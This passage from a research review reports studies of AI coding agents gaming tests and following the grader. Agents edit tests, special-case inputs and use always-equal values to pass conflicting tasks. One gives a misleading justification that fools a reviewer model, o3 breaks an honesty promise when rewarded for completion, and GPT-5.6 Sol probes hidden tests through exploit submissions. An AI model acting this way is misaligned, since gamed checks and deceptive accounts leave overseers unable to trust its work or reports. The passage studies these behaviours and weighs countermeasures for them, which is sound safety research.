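Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered task that the official fix or an empty patch still passed. They instructed agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as cheating. Agents could read and edit the test files and received feedback on up to ten submissions.

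GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. o3 passed 49% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. These are 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The agents used four methods. Some edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls so it could return a different result for the same input the second time. In one case of the fourth method, GPT-5 created a type of value that Python treats as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. Claude models mainly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

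Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with visible tests from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Some of the gain over several turns may therefore come from programs that fit the tests better without being more correct.

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

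| Remedy | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to stop and explain if a test is wrong | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench problems | Much weaker on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% |
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero | Lower scores on ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Prevented edits to the tests | Other methods still worked |
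| Let the agent flag a faulty task and end the episode | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Small loss on ordinary tasks, and much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Have another model review the record | Caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench | Caught only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench |

As one would expect of model judges, the reviewing models could be misled by an agent's justification for exploiting a test. In one example, the agent had to replace outdated settings in Django, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The reviewer, Claude Opus 4, accepted this explanation.

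These rates do not measure the share of ordinary passes that are illegitimate, because an agent on a sound task can usually pass by solving it, and the standard SWE-bench keeps its tests hidden. The results are more relevant to repair studies that show the model the scoring tests.

### Models that follow the grader

A model may follow instructions because the user wants it to, or because it expects the grader to reward it. Both reasons lead to the same code whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, so an ordinary benchmark can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about the grader.

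They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

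where R is the share of programs that mainly use double quotation marks. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. For their main results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that features with very high or low starting rates could be compared fairly. They also checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right one.

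They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more strongly. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the increase seems specific to the grader.

Another experiment made models choose between keeping a promise of honesty and completing a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before this extra training, so most of its change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. This is still evidence that its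 behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

Each comparison requires two training runs, each on about 20 million tokens of documents. Outside researchers can use the method on open models but usually not on closed ones, because it requires access to train the model. The models also did not always recall the invented facts while working on a task, which could hide some of the effect.

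Repeated submissions give a model more chances to learn about its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. A benchmark could prevent this by running the hidden tests only after the final submission, but the model would then lose feedback it could use to repair its code.
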